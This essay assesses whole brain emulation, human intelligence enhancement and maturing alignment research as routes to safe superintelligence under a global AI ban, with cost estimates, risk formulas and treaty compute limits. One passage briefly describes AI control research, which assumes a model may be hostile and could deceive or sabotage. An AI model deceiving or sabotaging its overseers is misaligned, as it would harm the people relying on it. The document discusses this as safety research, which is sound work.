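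The largest gap is in understanding how the brain learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) separates the brain's processes by how long they take. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and biologists have tested the equations that describe this response for decades. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days or weeks. These slower changes depend on gene activity and newly made proteins, which biologists understand far less well. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen writes that nobody knows much about the processes in a neuron that take longer than about five seconds, although thinking depends on them.

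Scanning can't fill this gap, because it destroys the synapse that researchers would need to watch. They could instead grow many neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine different ones after different lengths of time. The same 2026 analysis estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million $5–10 billion, but leaves open how many would be enough.

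An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories or learn anything new, so it couldn't spend years working out how to align a superintelligence. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* compares the usefulness of such a "one-minute-human" to that of a modern language model.

### Worms, flies, mice and people

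Researchers published the first worm connectome in 1986 and have completed nine more since. But the best recordings of a worm's neural activity still capture only about half its neurons, for a few minutes. When the worm moves freely, they capture less than a third, because current software can't follow its twisting body.

The fruit fly has become the leading test case for brain emulation. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) dates the first complete wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fly's brain to October 2024. The map contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. A group at Berkeley used it to build a working model with very simple simulated neurons. When the group stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. This was good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information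 about behaviour, though most of the model's neurons stayed inactive during the test.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected the Berkeley model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensations such as the taste of sugar into the brain model, reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and converts it into commands such as walking or grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Learning and hormones are largely missing. Critics noted that a few simple rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

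Eon's fly also lacks the nerve cord, which turns a real fly's brain signals into leg movements. A newer map, described in Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), covers 166,700 neurons in a male fly's whole central nervous system, so later models could include the cord.

Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. In 2025 a consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity from the same tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people are still correcting the wiring map. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully checked 104 of them by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

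Simulations of the whole human brain exist, but they rely on guesses. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even a digital twin that predicted brain activity well might be a simulation rather than an emulation.

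### Costs and dates

Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a whole mouse connectome could take 17 years, with human corrections alone costing $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks it could take five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and Google software that cuts the correction work by a factor of about 80.

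Activity data is harder to get. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, just over 1% of its brain, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure predicts activity in small animals, then applying what they learn to larger brains, though nobody has shown that this will work.

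The table gives Schons's estimates, which are explicitly optimistic, together with the possible delays and overruns.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | First convincing emulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | About 2029–2034 | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | 2030s, or ten years later | $1–10 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars |

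The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Even an emulation in the late 2040s would come before the stronger genetic methods are likely to produce adult researchers. But Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain, assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or personality. Copying a trusted alignment researcher would need a further advance, and there is no reliable date for that.

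AI could bring these dates forward. The 2026 analysis of emulation and the AI transition estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, to produce a human emulation, because growing cells and treating tissue take time. A ban is meant to prevent anyone from building such an AI. Schons expects existing kinds of AI to help greatly with some steps, but doubts that the time savings will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

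### Emulations as safe builders

A faithful brain emulation should keep the original person's values, so nobody would have to specify human values in code. Developers could also examine any part of the emulation's activity, pause the emulation, and repeat the same train of thought with one thing changed. The other hoped-for advantages are that emulations could think faster than humans and be copied.

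Early emulations would offer little of that speed or scale. The 2026 analysis estimates that one emulation at normal human speed would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. That would cost about $40,000 an hour. Faster connections between chips wouldn't help much beyond about five times human speed, because each chip couldn't update its own neurons fast enough. One percent of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 20 emulations.

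The analysis concludes that emulations couldn't compete with AI systems, which do intellectual work far more cheaply. Under a ban, though, the more relevant comparison would be with living researchers. A living researcher costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation would cost 40 times as much per hour of thinking, even at five times human speed. Governments might still pay to emulate a few exceptional minds. Running 20 emulations continuously for a year would cost about $7 billion. But emulating a good but unexceptional researcher would add little to what that person could do by staying alive.

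### Distorted minds and stolen copies

An imperfect copy of a brain might think well but have different values from the original person. Drugs that slightly alter brain chemistry can change people's moods and memories, and errors in an emulation's learning rules could have similar effects. According to the 2026 analysis, the result could be someone "effectively drunk or insane". Benson-Tilsen adds that the deeper brain structures most involved in values are more varied than the cortex, and so harder to model. A project under pressure might reproduce a person's reasoning long before it could reproduce their values.

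How serious this is depends partly on how well brains tolerate errors. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that brains, like artificial neural networks, probably keep working despite many small inaccuracies. Another replied that small random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a missing chemical pathway would distort the whole brain in the same direction, as a tiny dose of LSD does. Systematic errors of this kind are more worrying here because they could affect every copy and might show up only in unusual situations.

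Developers might also fill gaps in their knowledge by training part of a brain emulation to behave usefully. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this weakens the main argument that emulations would be safe, because the trained parts wouldn't be human. A partly trained copy might pass for a person for thirty seconds, then gradually behave less like one. Even a perfect copy could become untrustworthy after living in strange conditions, or after someone tried to make it smarter.

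Copying creates another danger. Anyone who stole an emulation could run as many copies as they had chips for, and a government or company could fill key positions with copies of one loyal person. The high cost would limit this at first, but not necessarily for long. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open emulation research, but consider computer security central to the question. Openness should make the technology safer if operators can secure the machines, but might make things worse if they can't.

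### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

A project could fail to emulate a person but still discover how brains learn so efficiently, and AI developers could then use that discovery. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the result neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying it closely enough to count as an emulation. Such a system could be as capable as a person but lack a person's compassion, and its makers might not understand the parts they had copied.

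*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers this the most likely result of any serious project. It argues that solving the whole problem would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad and much easier. There is already demand for partial results. Flourish, a company that wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", has raised $500 million.

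The opposing view is that researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it works. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene reached roughly this conclusion and expected emulation research to do little for AI. Their view is strongest for brain mapping, which reveals connections but not learning rules. One commenter on the article about net harm agrees with much of it but is enthusiastic about some mapping projects. The argument is weaker for a complete emulation, which also needs the learning rules that an AI developer would most want. Neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much about these rules.

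### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Even successful emulations might not remove the danger from superintelligence, because emulated people or someone else could still build it. Bostrom calls this a second transition, since AI could eventually become more powerful than any emulation. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, likewise says emulation might help people build safe AI but is "not a stable resting point".

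Let r_A be the chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligence directly. Let r_E be the chance of catastrophe from emulation, and r_A' the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence built after emulations exist. The world faces the second danger only if it survives the first, so emulation first is safer only if:

r_E + (1 − r_E) × r_A' < r_A

Rearranged, this becomes r_E < (r_A − r_A') ÷ (1 − r_A'). Suppose that building superintelligence directly carries a 20% risk and that emulated researchers would halve it to 10%. Emulation would then lower the total risk only if its own risk were below 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. If emulations sped up AI research as much as alignment research, r_A' might be no lower than r_A, in which case going through emulation would only add risk.

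The formula leaves out the possibility that the attempt produces brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose that brain-inspired AI would carry a 30% risk and emulation itself 5%. The total risk after a successful emulation would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. On these illustrative figures, attempting emulation is safer than the direct route, with its 20% risk, only if the chance of ending up with brain-inspired AI is below about 35%. Someone who thinks the attempt is much more likely to produce brain-inspired AI than an emulation should therefore oppose it, even if they would welcome a finished emulation.

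### How a ban changes the comparison

Without a ban, the comparison hardly matters, because AI would almost certainly overtake people before anyone emulated a human brain. A ban could give researchers time to develop emulations first. It could also let emulated researchers work on alignment without racing anyone, which would lower r_A'.

But a ban would also give ordinary alignment researchers more time. If their work cut the direct risk from 20% to 12% while r_A' stayed at 10%, emulation would have to carry less than about 2% risk to be worthwhile. The case for developing emulation first therefore weakens the longer a ban keeps making direct AI safer.

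A secure ban also removes the reason to hurry emulation. Bostrom points out that if emulation were sure to precede AI, speeding it up would only bring superintelligence closer and leave less time to prepare. Speed helps when the ban might collapse shortly before emulation would otherwise be ready. If emulation would take 25 years and the ban had a 4% chance of collapsing each year, the ban would have a 36% chance of lasting long enough. Finishing five years sooner would raise that to 44%, but a greater risk of brain-inspired AI could easily cancel this useful gain.

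### Whether MIRI's limits would stop emulation too

MIRI's draft treaty would barely affect research on emulating fly brains, since a gaming computer can run a fly-sized model. A mouse model with the simplest neurons would need about 20 processors, close to the 16 H100 chips that the draft lets people keep unmonitored. A human emulation would need about a thousand times as many processors as the mouse model, so nobody could legally run one outside a declared facility.

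The draft's main limits apply to training AI and may not cover an emulation. But an emulation that learns changes its synapses as it runs, so inspectors could reasonably treat running it as training. The 2026 analysis estimates that a human emulation would use 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 to 39 days and then need a licence to keep running. The draft's restrictions on better chips would also keep emulations expensive.

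A more permissive treaty would have to address brain-inspired AI. Joe Carlsmith roughly estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's intellectual work takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, far fewer than an emulation requires. About 15 H100s can do that many ordinary operations. If emulation research revealed an algorithm that efficient, someone might run a human-level AI on too few chips to trigger the treaty's monitoring.

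Governments could add brain mapping to the restricted research, as MIRI's commentary allows, but that would block emulation altogether. They could instead leave mapping unrestricted and confine research on learning rules to licensed laboratories. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* questions whether any laboratory could keep such findings secret until an emulation is complete.

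## Whether smarter people would make advanced AI safer

Enhanced and emulated researchers would face the same task. They would have to find a way to align a superintelligence and know that it would work before anyone switched the system on. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that greater intelligence could make this possible:

1. Present researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that only seems right.
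2. They can't learn by trial and error, because a failed attempt with a superintelligence would kill everyone.
3. People somewhat more intelligent than the best scientists might be able to tell the difference.
4. These people would still have human motives, so nobody would have to solve a second alignment problem for them.

### Knowing when a solution is right

Nuclear physicists can turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that knowing how to do this is very different from having a promising alchemical recipe, and ought to feel different. The alchemists couldn't feel the difference. Modern scientists also hold on to favourite theories until experiments refute them, and some never give them up. This usually does little harm, because other people can run the next experiment.

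A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on researchers' ability to recognise alignment proposals that would fail. Suppose researchers consider 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work. They accept 9 of those 10, but also accept 198, or a fifth, of the 990 that would fail. Only about 4% of the 207 accepted proposals would work. Now suppose smarter researchers have better ideas, so that 100 of the 1,000 would work, but they judge proposals no better. They accept 90 good proposals and 180 bad ones, so 33% of the accepted proposals would work. If they instead have only the original ideas and still accept 9 of the 10 good ones, but accept just one in a thousand bad ones, the share is about 90%.

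Enhancement would therefore have to make people much better at criticising their own ideas, which current genetic methods aren't designed to do. Polygenic scores for intelligence are based on tests whose questions have known answers. Scoring well on these tests is probably somewhat correlated with being good at self-criticism, but nobody can measure how often a person accepts a wrong idea in a field where the right answer is unknown.

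Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as an example of what is possible, because he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They hope enhanced researchers would notice their own rationalising so reliably that "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

In 1913 Einstein published an earlier version of general relativity with the wrong equations, and he defended it for about two years before replacing it. His mistake did little harm, but a similar one by researchers building a superintelligence could be disastrous, so they would need to be far more reliable than he was in his most famous work.

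Even Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement full-time, has doubts about this part of the plan. In *New cause area*, written as TsviBT (2026), Benson-Tilsen describes spending about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and becoming quite pessimistic that anyone will solve the problem. Enhanced people might help more by finding some other way to make the world safe.

### Other ways intelligence could reduce the danger

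Benson-Tilsen's wider case for enhancement, on the tsvibt blog, begins with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect a bias towards leaving things as they are. Under the test, anyone who opposes both increasing and decreasing something should explain why the present level is best. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were ideal, so more would probably help.

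Benson-Tilsen doesn't offer this as a real proof, and its first step is doubtful. A less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to invent superintelligence, which supporters of a ban should consider an advantage. The present level could also be special because laws and institutions have adapted to it. Benson-Tilsen gives this reply in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a companion article that collects arguments against enhancement. The test also supports a small increase much better than it supports a jump of 50 IQ points.

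A stronger argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open. It should therefore be much easier to build a powerful AI that does great harm than one that reliably does good. People who only want a powerful AI can keep trying and learn from each failure, until one of their systems is dangerous enough to kill everyone. People who want a safe one have to get it right the first time, so they gain more from extra thought. But enhancement would also help anyone who lacked the ideas to build a dangerous AI.

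Enhanced people might also weaken the case for building advanced AI. Its supporters hope it will cure cancer, slow ageing and make energy cheap. If millions of very able people were already making progress on these problems, there would be less reason to take the risk. David T, a commenter on *New cause area*, doubted that this would stop anyone from building it. In his view, developers build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner than human geniuses.

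Benson-Tilsen replied that what matters is how people justify AI in public, since opponents of a global ban can point to the cures it would delay. This is a better argument for keeping a ban than for adopting one, because the first strongly enhanced adults would probably arrive only after decades of prohibition, when governments might be under pressure to end it.

Smarter developers might also notice the danger sooner, just as someone who understands how viruses spread fears a used needle that looks harmless. If a large group of obviously more capable people refused to build superintelligence, today's developers could no longer dismiss their critics as ignorant. Benson-Tilsen concedes that very intelligent people can still talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

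### Red research and Blue research

In the companion article, Benson-Tilsen asks whether enhancement would speed up dangerous work more than protection against it. Many of its arguments are ones Benson-Tilsen doesn't fully believe, but some are serious enough to make an advocate of enhancement hesitate.

The article divides work on more capable AI into two rough types. Red research greatly scales up methods that already work, with big training runs, large salaries and a lot of public attention. Blue research is the search for new ideas about how to make machines think. Red research is more likely to produce a dangerous AI in the near future, while Blue research does more to bring one closer in the long run. Governments can detect the chips and electricity that Red research needs, but people can do Blue research on ordinary computers or just by talking to each other.

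Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more directly than Red research, because Blue research depends heavily on difficult ideas. Blue research also suits people who like solitary, technical and ambitious projects, as Benson-Tilsen suspects very intelligent people often do. Red research depends more on money and equipment, but its funding could attract enhanced people. Children today hear warnings about AI and also see how well AI work pays. Benson-Tilsen notes that plenty of talented people still choose to work on it.

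Smarter people might help alignment research less than they help AI development. AI developers can run an experiment and see whether their system improves. Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment researchers often can't, because the most important problems appear only in systems too dangerous to build. New training methods also combine easily with older ones, whereas progress in alignment often means discovering why a whole class of approaches won't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem, where researchers have proved that several natural strategies must fail. Newcomers need to learn such results before they can contribute, so adding more people helps less.

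The size of the gains matters too. Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment research benefits mainly from extremely able people, while research on more capable AI can also use large numbers of people who are only somewhat smarter. If embryo selection raised a whole generation's IQ by an illustrative 5 points, the number of people above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to 3,800 per million births, and the number above 175 from about 0.3 to 1.5. Embryo selection, the only genetic method now in use, would therefore produce thousands of people useful to AI developers for every person of the kind alignment research needs most.

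### Which objections survive a ban

A simple model shows how much a ban changes these arguments. Let A be the number of years it would take to solve alignment at the present pace, and C the number of years it would take to build superintelligence. Enhancement speeds up alignment research by a factor of a and capabilities research by a factor of c. A ban cuts capabilities research to a fraction b of its normal pace. Alignment comes first only if:

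A ÷ a < C ÷ (b × c)

Suppose that without enhancement, solving alignment would take 60 years (A) and building superintelligence would take 30 (C). If enhancement doubled the pace of both kinds of research and there were no ban, alignment would take 30 years and superintelligence 15, so superintelligence would still come first. Alignment would be solved first only if enhancement sped up alignment research more than twice as much as capabilities research.

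A ban that cut capabilities research to a quarter of its normal pace would reverse the order, with alignment solved after 60 years and superintelligence arriving after 120. Doubling the pace of both would then clearly help, because alignment would still come first and the wait would be halved. But if enhancement doubled the pace of alignment research and made secret capabilities research five times faster, superintelligence would arrive after 24 years and alignment would be solved after 30. These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the decades before enhanced people start work.

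| Objection to enhancement | What happens to it if a ban holds |
|---|---|
| AI companies recruit many enhanced people | Mostly disappears, because companies can't do large training runs |
| Alignment loses the race even if all research speeds up equally | Mostly disappears, because the ban holds back capabilities research |
| Enhanced people find much cheaper ways to build AI | Remains, and could undermine limits on computation |
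| Regulators can't keep up with cleverer researchers | Remains, because writing and enforcing laws takes time whatever people's IQs |
| Countries fight over who may use enhancement | Remains, and could break up the coalition that enforces the ban |
| People become more capable without becoming wiser | Remains, and matters most when they ask to lift the ban |

Blue research is the hardest of these problems, because a treaty can forbid it but inspectors would struggle to detect it. Benson-Tilsen compares it to tax evasion and film piracy, where small improvements in people's ability to avoid the rules can suddenly make the rules very hard to enforce. A ban would last longer if enhanced people mostly agreed with it.

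Rivalry between countries could also threaten the ban. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a government might rush to build AI if a rival were enhancing its population and refusing to share the technology. An agreement that allowed enhancement would therefore be safer if it gave every member access to the technology.

### Intelligence without wisdom

There are already many very intelligent people, and most don't work on AI safety. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that, if the world's average IQ were 100, about 7.5 million people would score above 145 (revised from 11 million). Almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might never have heard the arguments, but that explanation is now much weaker. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with skill at strategy. If so, enhancement might create new strategic problems without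 making people any better at solving them. David T made a similar point in the comments on *New cause area*.

Someone, apparently Benson-Tilsen, replied that this was a good question but still expected enhancement to be very valuable, and added that good parenting, other traits and a healthy intellectual culture would also matter a great deal. Benson-Tilsen told David T that enhanced children should be free to do what they want, and asked whether David T really thought the result would be bad overall.

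The figures show that a high IQ isn't enough to make someone work on AI risk, but not how many of these people have studied the question and decided that the risk is low or that someone else is better placed to deal with it. It would be more useful to know whether, among people who have looked closely at the arguments, the most able are more worried than the rest.

Philosophers debated a similar question well before the current arguments about AI. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it would be dangerous to make people more intelligent without also making them more moral. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they restate the argument and defend its main premise, that it is easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save that many. As science advances, more people gain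 access to weapons or technologies that could kill everyone, and Persson and Savulescu give AI as an example. Greater intelligence speeds up that process, so they think it makes the world more dangerous in one respect until people's morals improve.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) calls the premise implausible. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school can save many lives in minutes, and in 2009 Jasper Schuringa saved many by stopping a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare, while people nearly always have the opportunity to kill.

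Harris's better argument for linking intelligence to morality is that prejudice usually involves false beliefs about other people, so education and clearer thinking can reduce it. Persson and Savulescu agree that this helps but point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* describes the view of Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, who think cognitive and moral enhancement are connected and that it is a mistake to treat them separately.

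An AI researcher who knows that a project is dangerous but works on it for the money needs better motives. One who wants to help humanity but underestimates the danger needs better judgement, and stronger moral feelings might only make this person work harder. Harris discusses this difference between making people behave better and making them more motivated to be moral in *Moral Blindness* (2016).

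Persson and Savulescu want scientists to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because smarter scientists might sooner find ways to improve morality. But they admit that biological methods of moral enhancement are not close and may arrive too late.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with them that it is easier to harm than to help, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about intelligence. The disagreement depends on whether people who might cause harm already know how. If they do, extra intelligence adds little to the danger and helps the defence a lot. If today's methods could produce superintelligence with enough computation, limits on computation would control the main danger, and enhanced people could concentrate on making AI safe. If superintelligence still requires a major discovery, enhanced people might make that discovery.

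### Whether enhanced people would keep human values

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would only need to become intelligent enough to design a safe AI, so they wouldn't have to keep their values intact while their minds grew millions of times larger. That is a good reason to trust them more than a machine whose goals nobody understands.

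Ordinary human motives can still be dangerous. Riccardo Zucco, another commenter on *New cause area*, worried about "unaligned" enhanced people because emotion, tribalism and bias drive human behaviour. He suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted moral enhancement, but admitted that someone would have to decide what counted as a moral improvement. David T doubted that the children of rich, ambitious parents would grow up with good values if their parents taught them from birth that they were superior.

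In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that parents willing to use a controversial technology to enhance their children may be more reckless or overconfident than average, and may raise those children to serve a cause. If society then persecutes the children, they may have little loyalty to it. Even well-meaning teachers might struggle to guide students much smarter than themselves, or to notice when those students lie.

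Genetic selection for intelligence could directly change people's personalities. Benson-Tilsen cites a 2018 study by Savage and colleagues that found a genetic correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and autism, and of −0.36 between intelligence and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. With a correlation of 0.25, raising the genetic tendency towards intelligence by 4 standard deviations would raise the tendency towards autism by about 1 standard deviation on average, and stronger selection would raise it further. Neither condition implies bad values, but a trait such as concern for other people could shift in the same way if it had a weak genetic link to intelligence. Laboratories could correct for such shifts only in traits they knew how to predict.

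They could also shift such traits on purpose. A government might want a generation of brilliant people who followed orders. Benson-Tilsen would oppose any work to refine a polygenic score for obedience, though scores for other traits might also predict obedience a little.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to roughly the highest levels that people already reach, but thinks it would be imprudent to go far beyond them. This could change a person's values so completely that they no longer identified with their former self. Agar discusses this connection between enhancement and identity with the philosopher John Danaher in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014).

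This would be a personal loss, and also a practical problem for a strategy that relies on trusting enhanced people. A government might choose a researcher for their kindness and caution, and the treatment might then change both. Yudkowsky and Soares want people only slightly beyond the greatest scientists, which is near the limit of what Agar accepts. Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 standard deviations above average is well past that limit.

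As safeguards, Yudkowsky and Soares propose starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. These conditions suit adults much better than children, but the most promising strong methods of enhancement are genetic. A programme for adults could choose people with long records of good conduct, enhance them in small steps and stop if their behaviour changed. An embryo has no record, its character would become visible only years after the enhancement, and raising intelligence slowly would mean waiting a generation between steps.

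### Open access or a chosen team

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team" of enhanced people who would guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. A small team would be easier to select and supervise, but the rest of the world would depend on its judgement. Its members might share the same blind spots and stop checking one another's work. They might also become overconfident because they were smarter than everyone else, and the public might trust them too readily if they said it was safe to lift the ban.

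Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to be open to everyone, mainly because keeping it from most people would be unfair and probably unworkable. Parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease, so they have a strong claim to better versions of it. Wide access would also prevent a small group from gaining a large advantage. If most people became more capable, the majority who wanted to stop dangerous AI research would become more capable too. But some enhanced people would certainly want to do that research, and nobody could select for good character in advance.

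Wide access wouldn't prevent discrimination. One commenter on *New cause area* warned that people have often committed atrocities against groups they considered genetically inferior, and that a country that embraced enhancement might look down on a neighbour that banned it. Benson-Tilsen was less worried, because enhanced people would vary widely and overlap with everyone else, but agreed that the technology should be cheap and widely available.

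Governments may be able to combine the two approaches by letting all parents use enhancement while the ban continues to limit who can work on advanced AI. A licensed project could then recruit enhanced adults whose conduct its managers had observed for years, along with unenhanced people to check their work. This would avoid choosing a ruling group before birth, but it would work only if the ban could prevent everyone the project rejected from building advanced AI elsewhere.

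## Whether alignment research would mature under a ban

Enhanced researchers are probably decades away, and emulated ones may be too. For most of a long ban, people much like today's alignment researchers would therefore have to work out how to make AI safe, using whatever AI models the ban allowed. They would have more time, but they might lose funding, colleagues and the chance to study more powerful systems.

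### What a mature science would look like

Researchers in a mature science broadly agree on which problems matter and what would count as solving them. They build on one another's results, and they can use their theories to predict how something will behave before anyone builds it. Alignment needs this kind of prediction more than most fields, because researchers may get only one attempt at building a superintelligence.

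Alignment researchers don't yet agree on basic assumptions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes many rival programmes. Most companies rely on iterative alignment, in which they train a model, look for bad behaviour and train it again. This approach assumes, among other things, that progress will be smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. Researchers in AI control instead assume the worst case, that the model is hostile, and look for ways to get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. They may therefore give little weight to an experiment that reassures researchers who use iterative alignment.

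There is more agreement on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a scientific meeting Singapore organised in May. But people can agree that a problem deserves funding and still disagree about what would count as a solution.

The field is small but growing quickly. By a rough estimate, 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Arb Research puts the number in iterative alignment alone at more than 500 "in some sense", so the total depends heavily on who is counted. In 2019 the three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026 the first two of the three accepted 999, or 8.3%. Since 2019 these conferences have accepted 657 papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but only 27 on agent foundations, the mathematical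 study of goals and reasoning.

Alignment research is weakest at predicting how future models will fail. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) proposes, as future work, training an AI to forecast which failures the next generation of models will show, using the record of earlier generations. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to do more rigorous alignment research, says the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligence before the companies train it.

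A research field needs ways to find its mistakes, as well as time, to become reliable. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that physicists gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's special relativity. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where ideas are harder to test. Alignment researchers have no safe way to run a decisive test of their ideas, so most of their results could be wrong without their knowing it. After a thirty-year ban, there could be much more alignment research but just as much uncertainty about which results to trust.

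### Research that more people can't speed up

The main reason to expect time to help is that some ideas have to come one after another, since researchers often can't ask the next question until they have understood the last answer. Nate Soares makes this argument in *A note about differential technological development*, using a simplified example in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can do 900 of those years at the same time, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

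The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years. If advanced AI were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if the same research completed all 900 person-years of the other work.

Let W be the total work in person-years, N the number of researchers and S the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Then:

shortest possible time = the larger of S and W ÷ N

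By Soares's figures, 40 people could finish the work in 25 years if four worked on the long problems and 36 on everything else. Adding more people wouldn't shorten that time. So a field of 600 could lose nine-tenths of its members and still finish in 25 years.

Soares also considers a case in which only a tenth of the researchers do the job correctly, and only half the time. Then 600 people would do the work of 30 and need about 33 years, or 67 years if a ban drove half of them away. These numbers are illustrative, but the fewer good researchers there are in reality, the more a ban could hurt by driving some of them out.

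Soares believes the long chains are the main constraint. In his view, discoveries such as general relativity usually need someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Some fields also advance only when a new generation grows up with better tools and fewer mistaken assumptions. If alignment needs three such changes, no amount of money will fit them into five years. He has also observed that talented newcomers tend to start their own lines of research, so quadrupling a team doesn't cut the time to a quarter.

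One commenter on Soares's note objected that these examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up when more people join, as it did during wartime. Another replied that nobody yet knows what aligning a superintelligence would involve, even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers can help only after someone works that out. A third thought a less rigorous craft of alignment might be enough. Researchers would use each generation of safe AI to help align the next, and developers would agree not to build anything more powerful than they knew how to align. That would also require restraint, but the limit would rise in steps instead of staying fixed for decades.

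Better tools might also make it easier to divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on "parallelization technology", meaning ways to split up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is a team of AI agents working on a project. If existing agents could explore many versions of a theory at once, some of Soares's 25-year problems might take much less time. Nobody has shown that this would work for the conceptual problems he has in mind.

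### Whether the people and money would stay

A ban would stop the race to build more powerful AI from drawing in talented people. Arb Research estimates that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If one in ten of them moved to alignment, the field would gain about 500 people and nearly double in size.

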